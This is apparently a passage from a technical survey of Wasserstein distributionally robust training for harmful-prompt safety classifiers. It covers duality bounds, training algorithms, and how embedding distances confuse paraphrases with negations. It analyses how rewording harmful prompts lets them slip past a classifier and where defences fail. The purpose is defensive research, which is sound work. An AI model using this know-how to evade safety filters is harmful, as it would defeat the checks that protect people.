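The bound is exact because the adversary can split probability between plans. If one plan has a transport cost of 0.1 and a loss of 1, and another has a transport cost of 0.3 and a loss of 2, an even mixture has a transport cost of 0.2 and a loss of 1.5. The greatest achievable loss, plotted against the budget, is therefore a concave curve. At any point on the curve, some straight line touches it and never falls below it. The slope of that line is $\gamma$, the extra loss the adversary gains per unit of extra budget.

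Sinha and colleagues state this result for continuous losses and costs and adapt it to the infinite cost on label changes. With that cost, the search for each example covers only altered texts $x'$ that keep the original label $y_i$.

### Ten prompts and one budget

For the ten harmful prompts in the previous section, an average budget of $\rho=0.10$ was exactly enough to get the first three past the classifier, giving a worst-case error rate of 30%. A limit of 0.10 on each prompt allowed no errors.

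The dual gives the same 30%, with a loss of 1 for a missed prompt and 0 for a flagged one. For each prompt the adversary has only two options worth considering. It can leave the prompt alone, which is worth 0, or move it to the nearest rewording that gets through, which is worth $1-\gamma d_i$, where $d_i$ is the distance. So $\phi_\gamma=\max\{0,\,1-\gamma d_i\}$. With $\gamma=2$:

| Distance $d_i$ | Value of moving the prompt | $\phi_\gamma$ |
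|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 or more (seven prompts) | −0.6 or less | 0 |

The average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the ten prompts is 0.10, and adding $\gamma\rho=0.20$ gives a bound of 0.30, or 30%. Every $\gamma$ between 1.25 and 2 gives exactly this bound. A poorly chosen $\gamma$ still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. For example, $\gamma=3$ gives 35%.

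Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2022), in *Adversarial classification via distributional robustness with Wasserstein ambiguity*, use this dual to derive the knapsack view, in which the adversary allocates a budget across examples.

They also work out what kind of classifier training against this adversary favors. Let $\eta$ be the distance to misclassification of the closest correctly classified example. For a small enough budget, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus $\rho/\eta$. In the ten-prompt case $\eta=0.2$, so a budget of 0.01 produces a 5% worst-case error rate, and a classifier with $\eta=0.4$ would halve that. Training with a small budget therefore selects, among the classifiers with the fewest ordinary errors, the one with the largest $\eta$. A separate limit on each example stops favoring a larger $\eta$ once every example is farther from misclassification than the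 limit, because the worst-case error rate is then already zero.

With a larger budget, the average distance of the most vulnerable examples matters instead. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case error rate is at most $r$ exactly when $r$ times the average distance of the closest share $r$ of examples is at least $\rho$. The closest three of the ten prompts have an average distance of one third, and $0.3\times\tfrac13=0.10$ equals the budget, so the worst-case error rate is 30%. To lower it, training has to raise the average distance of those three prompts, and making the other seven even harder to disguise would not help.

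### The training algorithm

For a neural network, computing the worst case at a chosen budget is intractable. Sinha and colleagues therefore fix the price $\gamma$ and let the budget vary, so that training minimizes the average of $\phi_\gamma$. The developer supplies the training examples, $\gamma$, a sequence of step sizes $\alpha_t$, and the sets of permitted parameters and inputs. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

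1. Draw an example $z^t$ from the training data.
2. Find an altered example $\hat z^t$ that approximately maximizes $L(\theta^t,z)-\gamma c(z,z^t)$. The search starts at $z^t$ and takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises this quantity fastest. The experiments used 15 steps.
3. Update the parameters on the altered example: $\theta^{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\theta^t-\alpha_t\nabla_\theta L(\theta^t,\hat z^t)\big)$. "Proj" returns the parameters to the permitted set if the update has taken them outside it.

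The third step is an ordinary training update on $\hat z^t$. Changing $\theta$ also changes which altered example is worst, but the update doesn't need to account for this, because a slight shift in $z$ at the peak of the search has almost no effect on the value being maximized. The gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ therefore equals the gradient of the loss with $\hat z^t$ held fixed.

The method differs from that of Mądry and colleagues in the second step. Their search pulls each altered example back whenever it moves beyond a fixed distance from the original. This method instead penalises distance, so each example moves until going further would add more to the penalty than to the loss.

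The guarantees depend on the search in the second step finding the true maximum, which requires a smooth loss. Moving the input by a distance $u$ must change the gradient of the loss by at most $L_{zz}u$, for some constant $L_{zz}$. The cost must also curve upward at least as fast as half the squared distance. If $\gamma>L_{zz}$, then $\gamma$ times the cost curves upward faster than the loss can, so the loss minus this term has a single peak, which small uphill steps can reach.

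Suppose that moving an input a distance $u$ raises the loss by $u+u^2$, so that $L_{zz}=2$, and that the transport cost is $\tfrac12u^2$. With $\gamma=4$, the net gain is $u-u^2$, which peaks at $u=0.5$. With $\gamma=3$, it peaks at $u=1$. With $\gamma=2$, the net gain is $u$, and the search never reaches a peak. A real loss eventually levels off, but the net gain may then have several peaks, and the search can stop at a low one.

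So $\gamma$ has to be large, which keeps the moves short and limits the guarantees to small amounts of robustness. The guarantees also exclude networks built from ReLU units, a common component whose output has a sharp corner at zero. For those networks, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none exists. They recommend smooth substitutes such as exponential linear units.

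When the conditions hold, the average squared gradient of the training objective shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates, the usual rate for training without an adversary. Imprecision in the second step adds an error that more updates don't reduce. In practice, the method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

Sinha and colleagues tested the algorithm on the MNIST handwritten digits. Every training method reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. Under attack, all the adversarial methods beat ordinary training, and theirs did best against small changes. The single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. When they halved $\gamma$ to train against larger changes, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images, and the methods' results became harder to distinguish. Against large attacks, their method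 did worse than methods that train against changes to every pixel at once.

They also trained a simulated controller to balance a pole on a moving cart while the adversary disturbed the pole's motion. In tests with a pole of twice the mass, the robust controller lasted an average of 334 time steps out of a maximum of 400, and an ordinary one lasted 150. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 398.5 and 189.8. The adversary had never directly altered mass or gravity during training, so the benefit extended somewhat beyond the disturbances used there.

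### Keeping the radius fixed

A drawback of fixing $\gamma$ is that the adversary weakens as the classifier improves. With $\gamma=1.8$, the adversary in the ten-prompt case moves three prompts and uses a budget of 0.10. If training then doubles every distance, only the first prompt is still worth moving, which uses 0.04. An adversary with a fixed budget of 0.10 would move two. A developer who wants protection at a particular radius therefore can't tell in advance which $\gamma$ to use.

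In 2023, Bai and colleagues avoided $\gamma$ by approximating the worst-case loss for a small radius directly. Write $V(\varepsilon)$ for the worst-case loss in a $W_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, where the distance between two images is the largest change to any pixel. Then

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx V(0)+\varepsilon\Upsilon,\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_1^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

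The quantity $\Upsilon$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the input across the whole dataset. The matching attack changes each image in proportion to its own sensitivity, so an image with sensitivity $2\Upsilon$ changes by $2\varepsilon$.

They used this attack on CIFAR-10 images to test leading networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The radius was 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range. The networks averaged 57.66% accuracy when that limit applied to each image, but only 45.46% when it applied to the root-mean-square change across images. Accuracy under the per-image limit therefore overstated how well these networks resist an attacker who can change some images more than others.

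The attack worked only when it stopped using its allowed perturbation on images that the network already misclassified. With cross-entropy as the attack's objective, accuracy was 61.32%, higher than under the attack that limits every image equally, even though the adversary had strictly more options. A tester who uses a standard objective could easily conclude that a classifier is robust when the attack was just inefficient.

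The 2023 paper proposed training methods based on the approximation but did not test them. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, did so by extending TRADES, an established form of adversarial training. TRADES minimizes the loss on the original images plus a penalty for changing the prediction when an adversary alters them. The new version lets the adversary choose a coupling $\pi$ in a $W_2$ ball:

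$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta\sup_{\pi:\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[d^2]\le\varepsilon^2}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network's output, $d$ is the distance between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, and $\beta$, which they set to 6, controls the weight of the penalty.

A shared budget complicates training in batches, because the amount that one image may change depends on all the others. Before each batch, the method estimates $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training set, then adjusts the batch's budget according to the batch's sensitivity.

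Bai, He and their coauthors used this method to fine-tune five networks that already resisted attacks with the same size limit for every input. Fine-tuning took at most 20 passes through the data. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent.

| Original training data | Unaltered images | Limit on each image | Limit on the root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (original TRADES network) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
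| CIFAR-10 only (a more recent network) | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 20 million synthetic images (another network) | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

All five networks improved against the transport attack but lost some accuracy on unaltered images. The three trained on extra data also became weaker against attacks that apply the same limit to every image, perhaps because the fine-tuning used only the original CIFAR-10 images. The trade-off was poor for the network trained on extra photographs, which gained 1.15 points against the transport attack but lost more than 3 points on each of the other measures.

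These are also the best results from several configurations, and the choice of configuration mattered a lot. When the researchers fine-tuned every layer of one synthetic-data network at a high learning rate, its accuracy under the transport attack fell from 53.16% to about 19%. The comparison is with the networks before fine-tuning, so it doesn't separate the effect of the transport adversary from that of further adversarial training.

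### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training tends to cause robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall as training continues, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate. A transport adversary might seem to prevent this, since the transport ball already contains distributions other than the training set.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that training against a transport adversary did not prevent overfitting. They trained image classifiers for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and attacked the test images with changes of up to 8/255. One of the methods, UDR, still overfit even though it addresses the problem with a fixed $\gamma$ by adjusting this transport penalty during training. UDR raises $\gamma$ if the altered images have moved farther than the chosen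 radius on average, and lowers it if they have moved less.

They attribute the decline to sampling error, since the adversary moves only the training images, which are a limited sample. Their method, SR-WDRO, also lets the adversary reweight the images within a KL limit after moving them. HR, another method in the comparison, combines a KL limit with conventional adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

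| Training method | Unaltered images | Attacked images, best point in training | Attacked images, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional adversarial training | 84.80 | 52.91 | 45.16 |
| UDR (transport) | 83.87 | 53.23 | 46.60 |
| HR (conventional with KL limit) | 83.95 | 51.23 | 47.32 |
| SR-WDRO (transport with KL limit) | 83.34 | 51.95 | 48.58 |

The second budget roughly halved the decline, from 6.63 points with UDR to 3.36 with SR-WDRO. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, it reduced the decline less, from 7.28 points to 5.86. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the decline shrank from 6.81 points to 2.61.

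But UDR had the highest accuracy at its best point, so a developer who monitors accuracy on separate attacked examples and keeps the best version of the classifier would do slightly better with UDR than with SR-WDRO. The second budget is more useful when the developer can't identify the best point, for example because the attacks available for monitoring differ from the ones the classifier will face. Raising the KL limit from 0 to 0.2 also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 84.8% to 80.4%.

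The same table provides little evidence that a transport adversary is better than a conventional one. At their best, the two differ by 0.32 points, about the size of the variation between runs. However, the test attacks limited the change to each image separately, which is the setting conventional adversarial training prepares for.

### Intersecting two balls

A ball large enough to contain the true distribution also contains many implausible ones, and defending against those can make a classifier worse than it needs to be. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, remove some of them with a second dataset. If the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon$ of the training set $P_n$ and within $\hat\varepsilon$ of an auxiliary set $\hat P$, it must lie where the two balls overlap. Training then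 minimizes

$$\sup_{Q:\;W_1(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon,\;W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\hat\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\alpha}L(\theta,x+u,y)\Big].$$

The balls allow for the difference between the data collected and the data the classifier will receive, and the inner maximum allows for an attacker who changes each input by at most $\alpha$. Changing a label has a finite transport cost in this version, so the adversary may also relabel some examples.

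With one ball, this can be solved efficiently for logistic regression, a classifier that bases its score on a weighted sum of the inputs. Selvi and colleagues prove that with two balls the problem is NP-hard, even if each dataset has only one example. They solve an approximation instead, which needs constraints for every pair of training and auxiliary examples, or a million pairs for two sets of 1,000 examples.

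They tested the method on ten public tabular datasets, using 15% of each for training and 40% for testing. A program generated the auxiliary set by imitating the remaining 45%. They also trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, using digits written by other people as the auxiliary set. The table shows error rates under attack for four of the tabular datasets and for the digits. "Mixed data" means conventional adversarial training on the training and auxiliary sets together.

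| Data | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, mixed data | One ball | Two balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| audio | 21.43% | 21.54% | 17.03% | 11.76% | 9.01% |
| ecoli | 16.30% | 14.67% | 13.26% | 11.11% | 9.78% |
| spect | 33.75% | 29.69% | 25.78% | 25.47% | 21.56% |
| spam | 11.35% | 10.23% | 10.16% | 9.83% | 9.81% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.93% | 3.36% | 2.54% | 2.40% | 2.12% |

Using two balls gave the lowest error rate on all ten tabular datasets and on the digits. Using one ball did better than mixing the data, even though it did not use the auxiliary set, so on these small datasets most of the benefit came from allowing for sampling error. The improvement was smallest on the spam data, the only tabular dataset of messages, where the second ball lowered the error rate by only 0.02 points.

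For a safety classifier, the auxiliary set might be synthetic prompts or a collection of known jailbreaks. The difficulty is choosing $\hat\varepsilon$. Selvi and colleagues chose their radii by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out training data. That is reasonable if future data come from the same source, but attackers change their methods in response to the classifier. If a new attack is unlike anything in the auxiliary set, the second ball may exclude it, and the classifier would be less robust to it than one trained with a single ball.

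### Running the search on text

None of these experiments trained a classifier on text. The neural-network results come from images, and the results for intersecting balls come from tabular data and digits, so it is unknown whether the gains would be similar for text. Selvi and colleagues leave that application to future work.

The dual can be used for text as well as images because it needs only a loss and a transport cost, which can be anything that assigns a number to a change. The second step of the algorithm can't be applied directly to text, because it makes many tiny changes to the input and a word cannot change by a tiny step. A developer could change the embeddings of the words instead, as CAT and CAPO do for language models. But the resulting vectors may not correspond to any text that a person could send, so robustness to them might be partly wasted. The smoothness constant $L_{zz}$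 of a guard model built from a language model could also be very large. $\gamma$ would then have to be so large that the guarantee covers only changes too small to turn one word into another.

Another option is to search a list of rewrites. Suppose that a harmful prompt has a loss of 0.1 as written, and that a program has produced three rewordings:

| Version | Loss | Cost | Loss − cost ($\gamma=1$) | Loss − 3 × cost ($\gamma=3$) |
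|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Light rewording | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Heavy rewording | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Complete rewrite | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −3.8 |

With $\gamma=1$ the classifier trains on the heavy rewording, and with $\gamma=3$ on the light one. With $\gamma=5$ no rewording raises the loss by more than $\gamma$ times its transport cost, so the classifier trains on the original. Checking every rewrite on a finite list finds the true maximum without any smoothness condition, and strong duality still holds because the adversary's problem is a finite linear program. But the worst case covers only the rewrites on the list, and the choice among them depends on the transport costs assigned to them. If the complete rewrite had a cost of 0.3 instead of 2.0, the classifier would train on it at all three values of $\gamma$.

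## Distance between texts and distance between meanings

A good ground cost for a safety classifier would be small between a harmful request and its paraphrase, and large between a harmful request and a harmless one. Common measures of distance between texts often do the opposite. For example, of three invented prompts, "How do I hurt my brother?" and "What would cause my brother the most pain?" are harmful and ask for much the same thing, while "How do I help my brother?" is harmless. The harmless question differs from the first prompt by one word, while the paraphrase takes seven word changes. If distance is the number of changed words, any radius that covers the paraphrase also covers the harmless question, and training then teaches the classifier to flag the harmless question too.

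### Five candidate costs

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, by character or by word. The inner search tries such edits and keeps the ones that most increase the classifier's loss. The result is always text, though often misspelled or ungrammatical. Typing errors and disguised spellings count as near the original, which is useful because attackers use them, but a restructured sentence counts as far from it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the share of words in common between pairs of short software and clinical instructions. An instruction and its reversal had about 72% in common, but an instruction and a faithful restatement had only 6%. People usually reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word, whereas restating it replaces most of the words.

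Word substitution replaces words with alternatives from a permitted list, usually of synonyms. The search typically starts with the words that most influence the classifier's verdict. The result is usually readable but keeps the original sentence structure, so the method can change "hurt" to "injure" but cannot produce the question about pain. Substitutions can also be ungrammatical or change the meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, show one that turned "have continued to operate" into "have incessant to operate". They also point out that replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning.

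A third option is to measure how far the embeddings of the individual tokens move. The search can then take tiny steps, as in CAT and CAPO, but the resulting vectors rarely match any real text. The number and order of the tokens also stay fixed, so a small movement might represent a swapped word but not a longer or reordered sentence. Tokens with nearby embeddings are not always synonyms either, because models learn embeddings largely from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts.

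Sentence embeddings represent a whole text as one vector, so two texts can be close even if they share few words. Developers usually compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, it converts directly into squared distance:

$$\|E(x)-E(x')\|^2 = 2-2\cos\big(E(x),E(x')\big).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the embedding of text $x$. The search can score real rewrites by this distance, or it can move the vector itself, which again gives a result that is not text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how many real sentences lie close to a given vector for two filters, one for questions about whether a chatbot is a robot and one for medical questions. They drew a small cube around the embedding of each training question, generated altered versions of the questions, and counted how many fell inside any cube.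 With cubes extending 0.005 in each direction, the counts were 2,821 of 144,500 (2%) for the robot questions and 10 of 11,209 (0.09%) for the medical ones. Cubes ten times as wide held 38% and 28%. A classifier could therefore be fully robust inside the small cubes and still have no protection against almost all of the altered questions.

The last option replaces measured distance with a fixed set of paraphrases for each prompt, written by people or a program. Moving a prompt to any text outside its set has infinite cost. The search scores every paraphrase and picks the one with the highest loss, so the result is readable and may have a completely different structure from the original. If moving to a paraphrase has zero cost, the adversary replaces every prompt with its worst version, which is adversarial training on paraphrases. If each move has a cost of 1, a $W_1$ radius of 0.3 lets the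 adversary reword 30% of the prompts. The radius then describes how many people reword their prompts, rather than how heavily they reword them.

The quality of a paraphrase set depends on the program that writes it. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check altered sentences, including 100 that the language model Vicuna had rephrased. Nearly all of Vicuna's versions were grammatical, but the annotators judged that only 70% to 88% kept the original label, depending on the annotator and the dataset, and they often disagreed about which ones did. In one case, Vicuna changed a question about whether the chatbot was human into a question about whether the user enjoyed conversation.

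### Labels inside the radius

Le and colleagues build an infinite penalty on label changes into their ground cost. This keeps the recorded label attached to a text as the text changes, but it does not solve this problem. If the adversary replaces "hurt" with "help", the recorded label is still "harmful", because the formula has no term for whether a person would agree with that label.

So the method needs a radius that includes the paraphrases and excludes texts with a different label. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives a definition that makes this condition exact, although he developed it for checking systems that compare embeddings, such as document search. For each text $x$, the developer lists a set $G_{\text{inv}}(x)$ of rewrites that keep the meaning and a set $G_{\text{sig}}(x)$ of edits that change it. Then

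$$R^2_{\text{inv}}=\max_{x'\in G_{\text{inv}}(x)}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2,\qquad R^2_{\text{sig}}=\min_{x'\in G_{\text{sig}}(x)}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2,$$

$$\Delta^2=R^2_{\text{sig}}-R^2_{\text{inv}}.$$

The embedding has selective sensitivity at $x$ if $\Delta^2>0$, which means every listed paraphrase is closer to $x$ than every listed change of meaning. A radius covers all the paraphrases if it is at least $R_{\text{inv}}$ and excludes all the changes of meaning if it is below $R_{\text{sig}}$. A single radius can do both only when $\Delta^2$ is positive.

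In an invented example, a harmful prompt has paraphrases at distances of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.6, and the nearest text of opposite meaning, which is harmless, is at 0.4. The gap is $0.16-0.36=-0.20$, so no radius covers all three paraphrases without also covering the harmless text. A radius of 0.6 covers all four texts, while a radius just under 0.4 excludes the harmless text but leaves the classifier vulnerable to the third paraphrase.

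Replacing the radius with a price on distance, as in the algorithm of Sinha and colleagues, doesn't help. Suppose the classifier gives the harmless text a harm score of 0.05 and the third paraphrase a score of 0.3. Both carry the recorded label "harmful", so their cross-entropy losses are about 3.0 and 1.2. With squared distance as the cost and a price of $\gamma$, the adversary compares

$$3.0-0.16\gamma \quad\text{with}\quad 1.2-0.36\gamma.$$

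The harmless text has the higher value whatever the penalty on distance, because it is closer and raises the loss more. The better the classifier recognizes harmless text, the more the adversary gains by choosing it. If the same text also appears in the training set with its correct label, the two copies pull the score in opposite directions. With equal weight on each, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.5, which is a common threshold for flagging.

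$\Delta^2$ is a strict test because it compares the farthest paraphrase with the nearest change of meaning. One strange paraphrase can make it negative even if a smaller radius would be useful. A positive value applies only to the texts on the lists, and adding texts can lower the value but never raise it.

Chen and colleagues observed the same conflict in training. Their main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms. For BERT, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%. They also tested replacing a word with its opposite, which should usually change the verdict. The share of these replacements that left the verdict unchanged rose from 57% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa. This side effect depends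 on the training method. Another method, A2T, reduced the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT to 22% and left the share for opposites about the same.

### Where embedding models place negations

How often real embeddings have this problem depends on the texts. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared paraphrases with simple negations in eight recent embedding models and two older ones. Most of the models placed "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to its negation than to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost identical in meaning. Across all pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the negation was closer about 23% of the time in the recent models and 27% in the older ones. For pairs rated as roughly equivalent, it was closer about half the time.

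These figures compare one paraphrase with one negation, but a developer choosing a radius has the harder task of dealing with many of each. Koomullil had GPT-5 rewrite 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Each question got 25 rewrites that kept its meaning and 15 that changed it, and three language models checked them. $\Delta^2$ was positive for only 30% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and for 20% with an open model. For the other questions, no radius would have separated the two groups of rewrites.

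The result depended strongly on the kind of edit. The table shows how often $\Delta^2$ was positive with OpenAI's model when each list contained only one kind of edit. Koomullil ran this comparison after seeing the overall result, so it is exploratory.

| Rewrites that keep the meaning | Edits that change the meaning | Positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals and punctuation | Different name or entity | 96.7% |
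| Spacing, capitals and punctuation | Negation | 86.5% |
| Synonyms | Negation | 83.6% |
| Full paraphrase | Different name or entity | 84.7% |
| Full paraphrase | One changed detail, such as a date | 45.0% |

A radius that covers only light edits is therefore often workable. But people who want to evade a classifier can paraphrase fully, and small changes of meaning are hardest to exclude when the radius must cover full paraphrases.

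Longer texts gave much better results. With 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, $\Delta^2$ was positive for all 64 in OpenAI's model and for 63 in the open one. This is surprising, because changing a single word should affect the embedding of a long text less than that of a short one. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. In Koomullil's paragraphs, the median gap for OpenAI's model was 0.39, so in a typical paragraph even the closest change of meaning had a similarity of no more than about 0.81. The two studies used different embedding models, but a difference this large suggests that the edits to the paragraphs changed more than one word. The good result may not extend to a long prompt that is harmful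 only because of a single word.

Frias argues that comparisons like these can make embeddings look worse than they are, because paraphrases usually change more words than negations do. He tested nine configurations of embedding models. When he compared ordinary reversals with full restatements, the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 cases. But when the paraphrases shared as many words with the original as the reversals did, the two best configurations placed the paraphrase closer with a probability of 0.79 to 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so these configurations do represent some of the difference in meaning.

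That is encouraging for anyone building a better distance, but the plain distance is still inadequate because attackers have no reason to keep most of their original words. Frias also found that the best cutoffs for lightly edited and heavily rewritten texts differed by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity, so no single radius is best for both. A deployed system that used such a cutoff to catch instructions whose meaning had changed missed all 56 of them. One had changed from withholding a study drug to administering it, with a similarity of 0.96. The evidence is limited, with only ten pairs of each kind per task, all labeled by one person.

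### Moving vectors in place of words

Searching over real text is slow, so researchers often move embeddings as a stand-in for rewording. This works better when the range of movement is based on real rewrites. Casadio and colleagues drew a box around the embeddings of each question and its rewrites. For the robot questions, boxes built from word-level changes contained 48% of the altered sentences, compared with 38% for cubes of similar volume. Some of this advantage may arise because the test sentences were altered in the same ways as the rewrites used to build the boxes.

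They built the boxes from character changes, word changes and Vicuna's paraphrases, then trained classifiers against the worst point in each box. The table shows recall and precision (the share of caught questions that were relevant) on altered test questions before and after this training.

| Filter and embedding model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 22 million parameters | 89.6% → 95.2% | 95.2% → 92.4% |
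| Robot questions, 22 million parameters | 71.9% → 94.7% | 94.8% → 81.3% |
| Robot questions, 2.7 billion parameters | 69.8% → 99.0% | 95.5% → 58.5% |

The medical filter improved with few drawbacks. With the largest embedding model, however, the robot filter caught nearly everything it should have, but about two in five of the questions it flagged were about something else. The boxes in that model's space were far larger in volume, so they probably contained many unrelated sentences, as expected from the label argument. Vicuna's faulty paraphrases may have made this worse by stretching the boxes toward other subjects.

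Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, use moved vectors to test a theory about Wasserstein balls. The theory concerns in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. They study a simplified model that predicts numbers and an adversary that shifts the distribution of tasks by up to $\rho$ in $W_2$ distance. If $m$ is the size of each of the model's attention heads and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, they prove that

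$$\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\text{ordinary error}+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$. They conclude that the radius a model can tolerate grows with $\sqrt m$, so doubling it takes heads four times as large. They also conclude that the number of extra examples needed to keep the error down grows with $\rho^2$.

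For the text experiment, they took 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative. An unchanged BERT model turned the sentences into vectors, and a small classifier on top learned to predict the label. They shifted all of a sentence's token embeddings by the same vector, scaling that vector until the average embedding had moved by $\rho$. Accuracy fell smoothly as $\rho$ grew, and the number of extra examples needed to reach 80% accuracy rose roughly with $\rho^2$.

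The authors say that this does not impose an exact Wasserstein constraint, because it controls the average embedding but not the spread of the embeddings around it. They present the experiment only as a sanity check. It is also unclear how strong the adversary was, because one appendix calls the change "worst-case" while another describes a random direction. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a random shift typically changes a linear score only about 1/28 as much as the worst shift of the same length. Since no words changed, the experiment can't show how the classifier would handle a reworded review.

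A separate experiment in the same paper did involve safety, with language models sorting texts as safe or unsafe after seeing four labeled examples, some of them mislabeled. The share of wrong labels that a model could tolerate rose from 0.37 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.60 at 3 billion, then dipped to 0.57 at 7 billion. The authors call these flipped labels a proxy too, and flipping a label resembles rewording a text even less than moving a vector does. A model that still sorts texts correctly when most of its examples are mislabeled is probably relying on what it had already learned about unsafe content.

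### Learning the distance

The main reply to the label argument is that nobody has to use an off-the-shelf distance. *Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) proposes learning the ground cost from data. A common form puts weights on the embedding's dimensions, or on combinations of them, through a matrix $W$:

$$d_W^2(x,x')=\big(E(x)-E(x')\big)^{\top}W\,\big(E(x)-E(x')\big).$$

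Suppose that in the invented example, the third paraphrase differs from the original only along a direction that tracks wording, and the harmless text only along one that tracks intent. Giving intent four times the weight raises the squared distance to the harmless text from 0.16 to 0.64 and leaves the squared distance to the paraphrase at 0.36. The gap becomes $0.64-0.36=0.28$, and any radius from 0.6 up to just under 0.8 covers all the paraphrases and excludes the harmless text.

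This requires an embedding that contains the relevant information in a usable form, and some embeddings do for negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text embeddings from models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept changed the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The embeddings therefore contained information about negation, even though ordinary similarity scores reflected it poorly.

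Learning the weights also requires labeled comparisons. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) describes a version that uses pairs marked as similar or dissimilar, and another that uses triplets of a text, a similar text and a dissimilar one. It also gives a variant that tolerates a certain share of wrong triplets. For a safety classifier, "similar" would have to mean equally harmful rather than alike in general meaning, because a polite paraphrase of an insult can keep most of the meaning and lose the harm. Whoever labels the comparisons therefore makes much the same judgment that the classifier is supposed to learn. Deciding whether a rewrite is still harmful is somewhat easier than defining harm for every possible text, but a distance that perfectly measured differences in harm would already do most of the classifier's job.

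Modest amounts of data can improve an embedding distance. Cao gave more weight to the embedding dimensions that favored paraphrases over negations. On a harder test, the eight recent models had to pick the correct paraphrase from three sentences containing negations and opposites, and their average accuracy was 59%. Weights learned from simple negations raised this by only 2 points. Weights learned from 200 examples of the harder kind raised it by about 15 points, and 1,000 examples added little more. The training examples evidently need to resemble the changes that the distance will have to handle.

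Chen and colleagues changed the representation itself, training BERT to pull synonym versions of a sentence closer and push versions with an opposite word away. When a word was swapped for its opposite, the model wrongly kept its verdict 34% of the time, down from 57% with ordinary training. Synonym attacks succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 37% for ordinary training and 11% for SAFER. Accuracy on the original sentences did not fall. The method reduced but did not eliminate the conflict between the two goals.

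A learned distance may also fail on text by a different author. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap to correct for how heavily a text had been reworded. Its balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5, was 0.75 on one set of instructions and 0.53 on a set written separately. Faithful rewrites shared 11% to 50% of their words with the original in the first set and 6% to 79% in the second, so a given overlap was not equally good evidence of a faithful rewrite in both. A developer who had tested the rule only on the first set would have thought it worked. Attackers are also different authors, and they can change how they write once they learn what the classifier catches.

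## What a robustness guarantee covers

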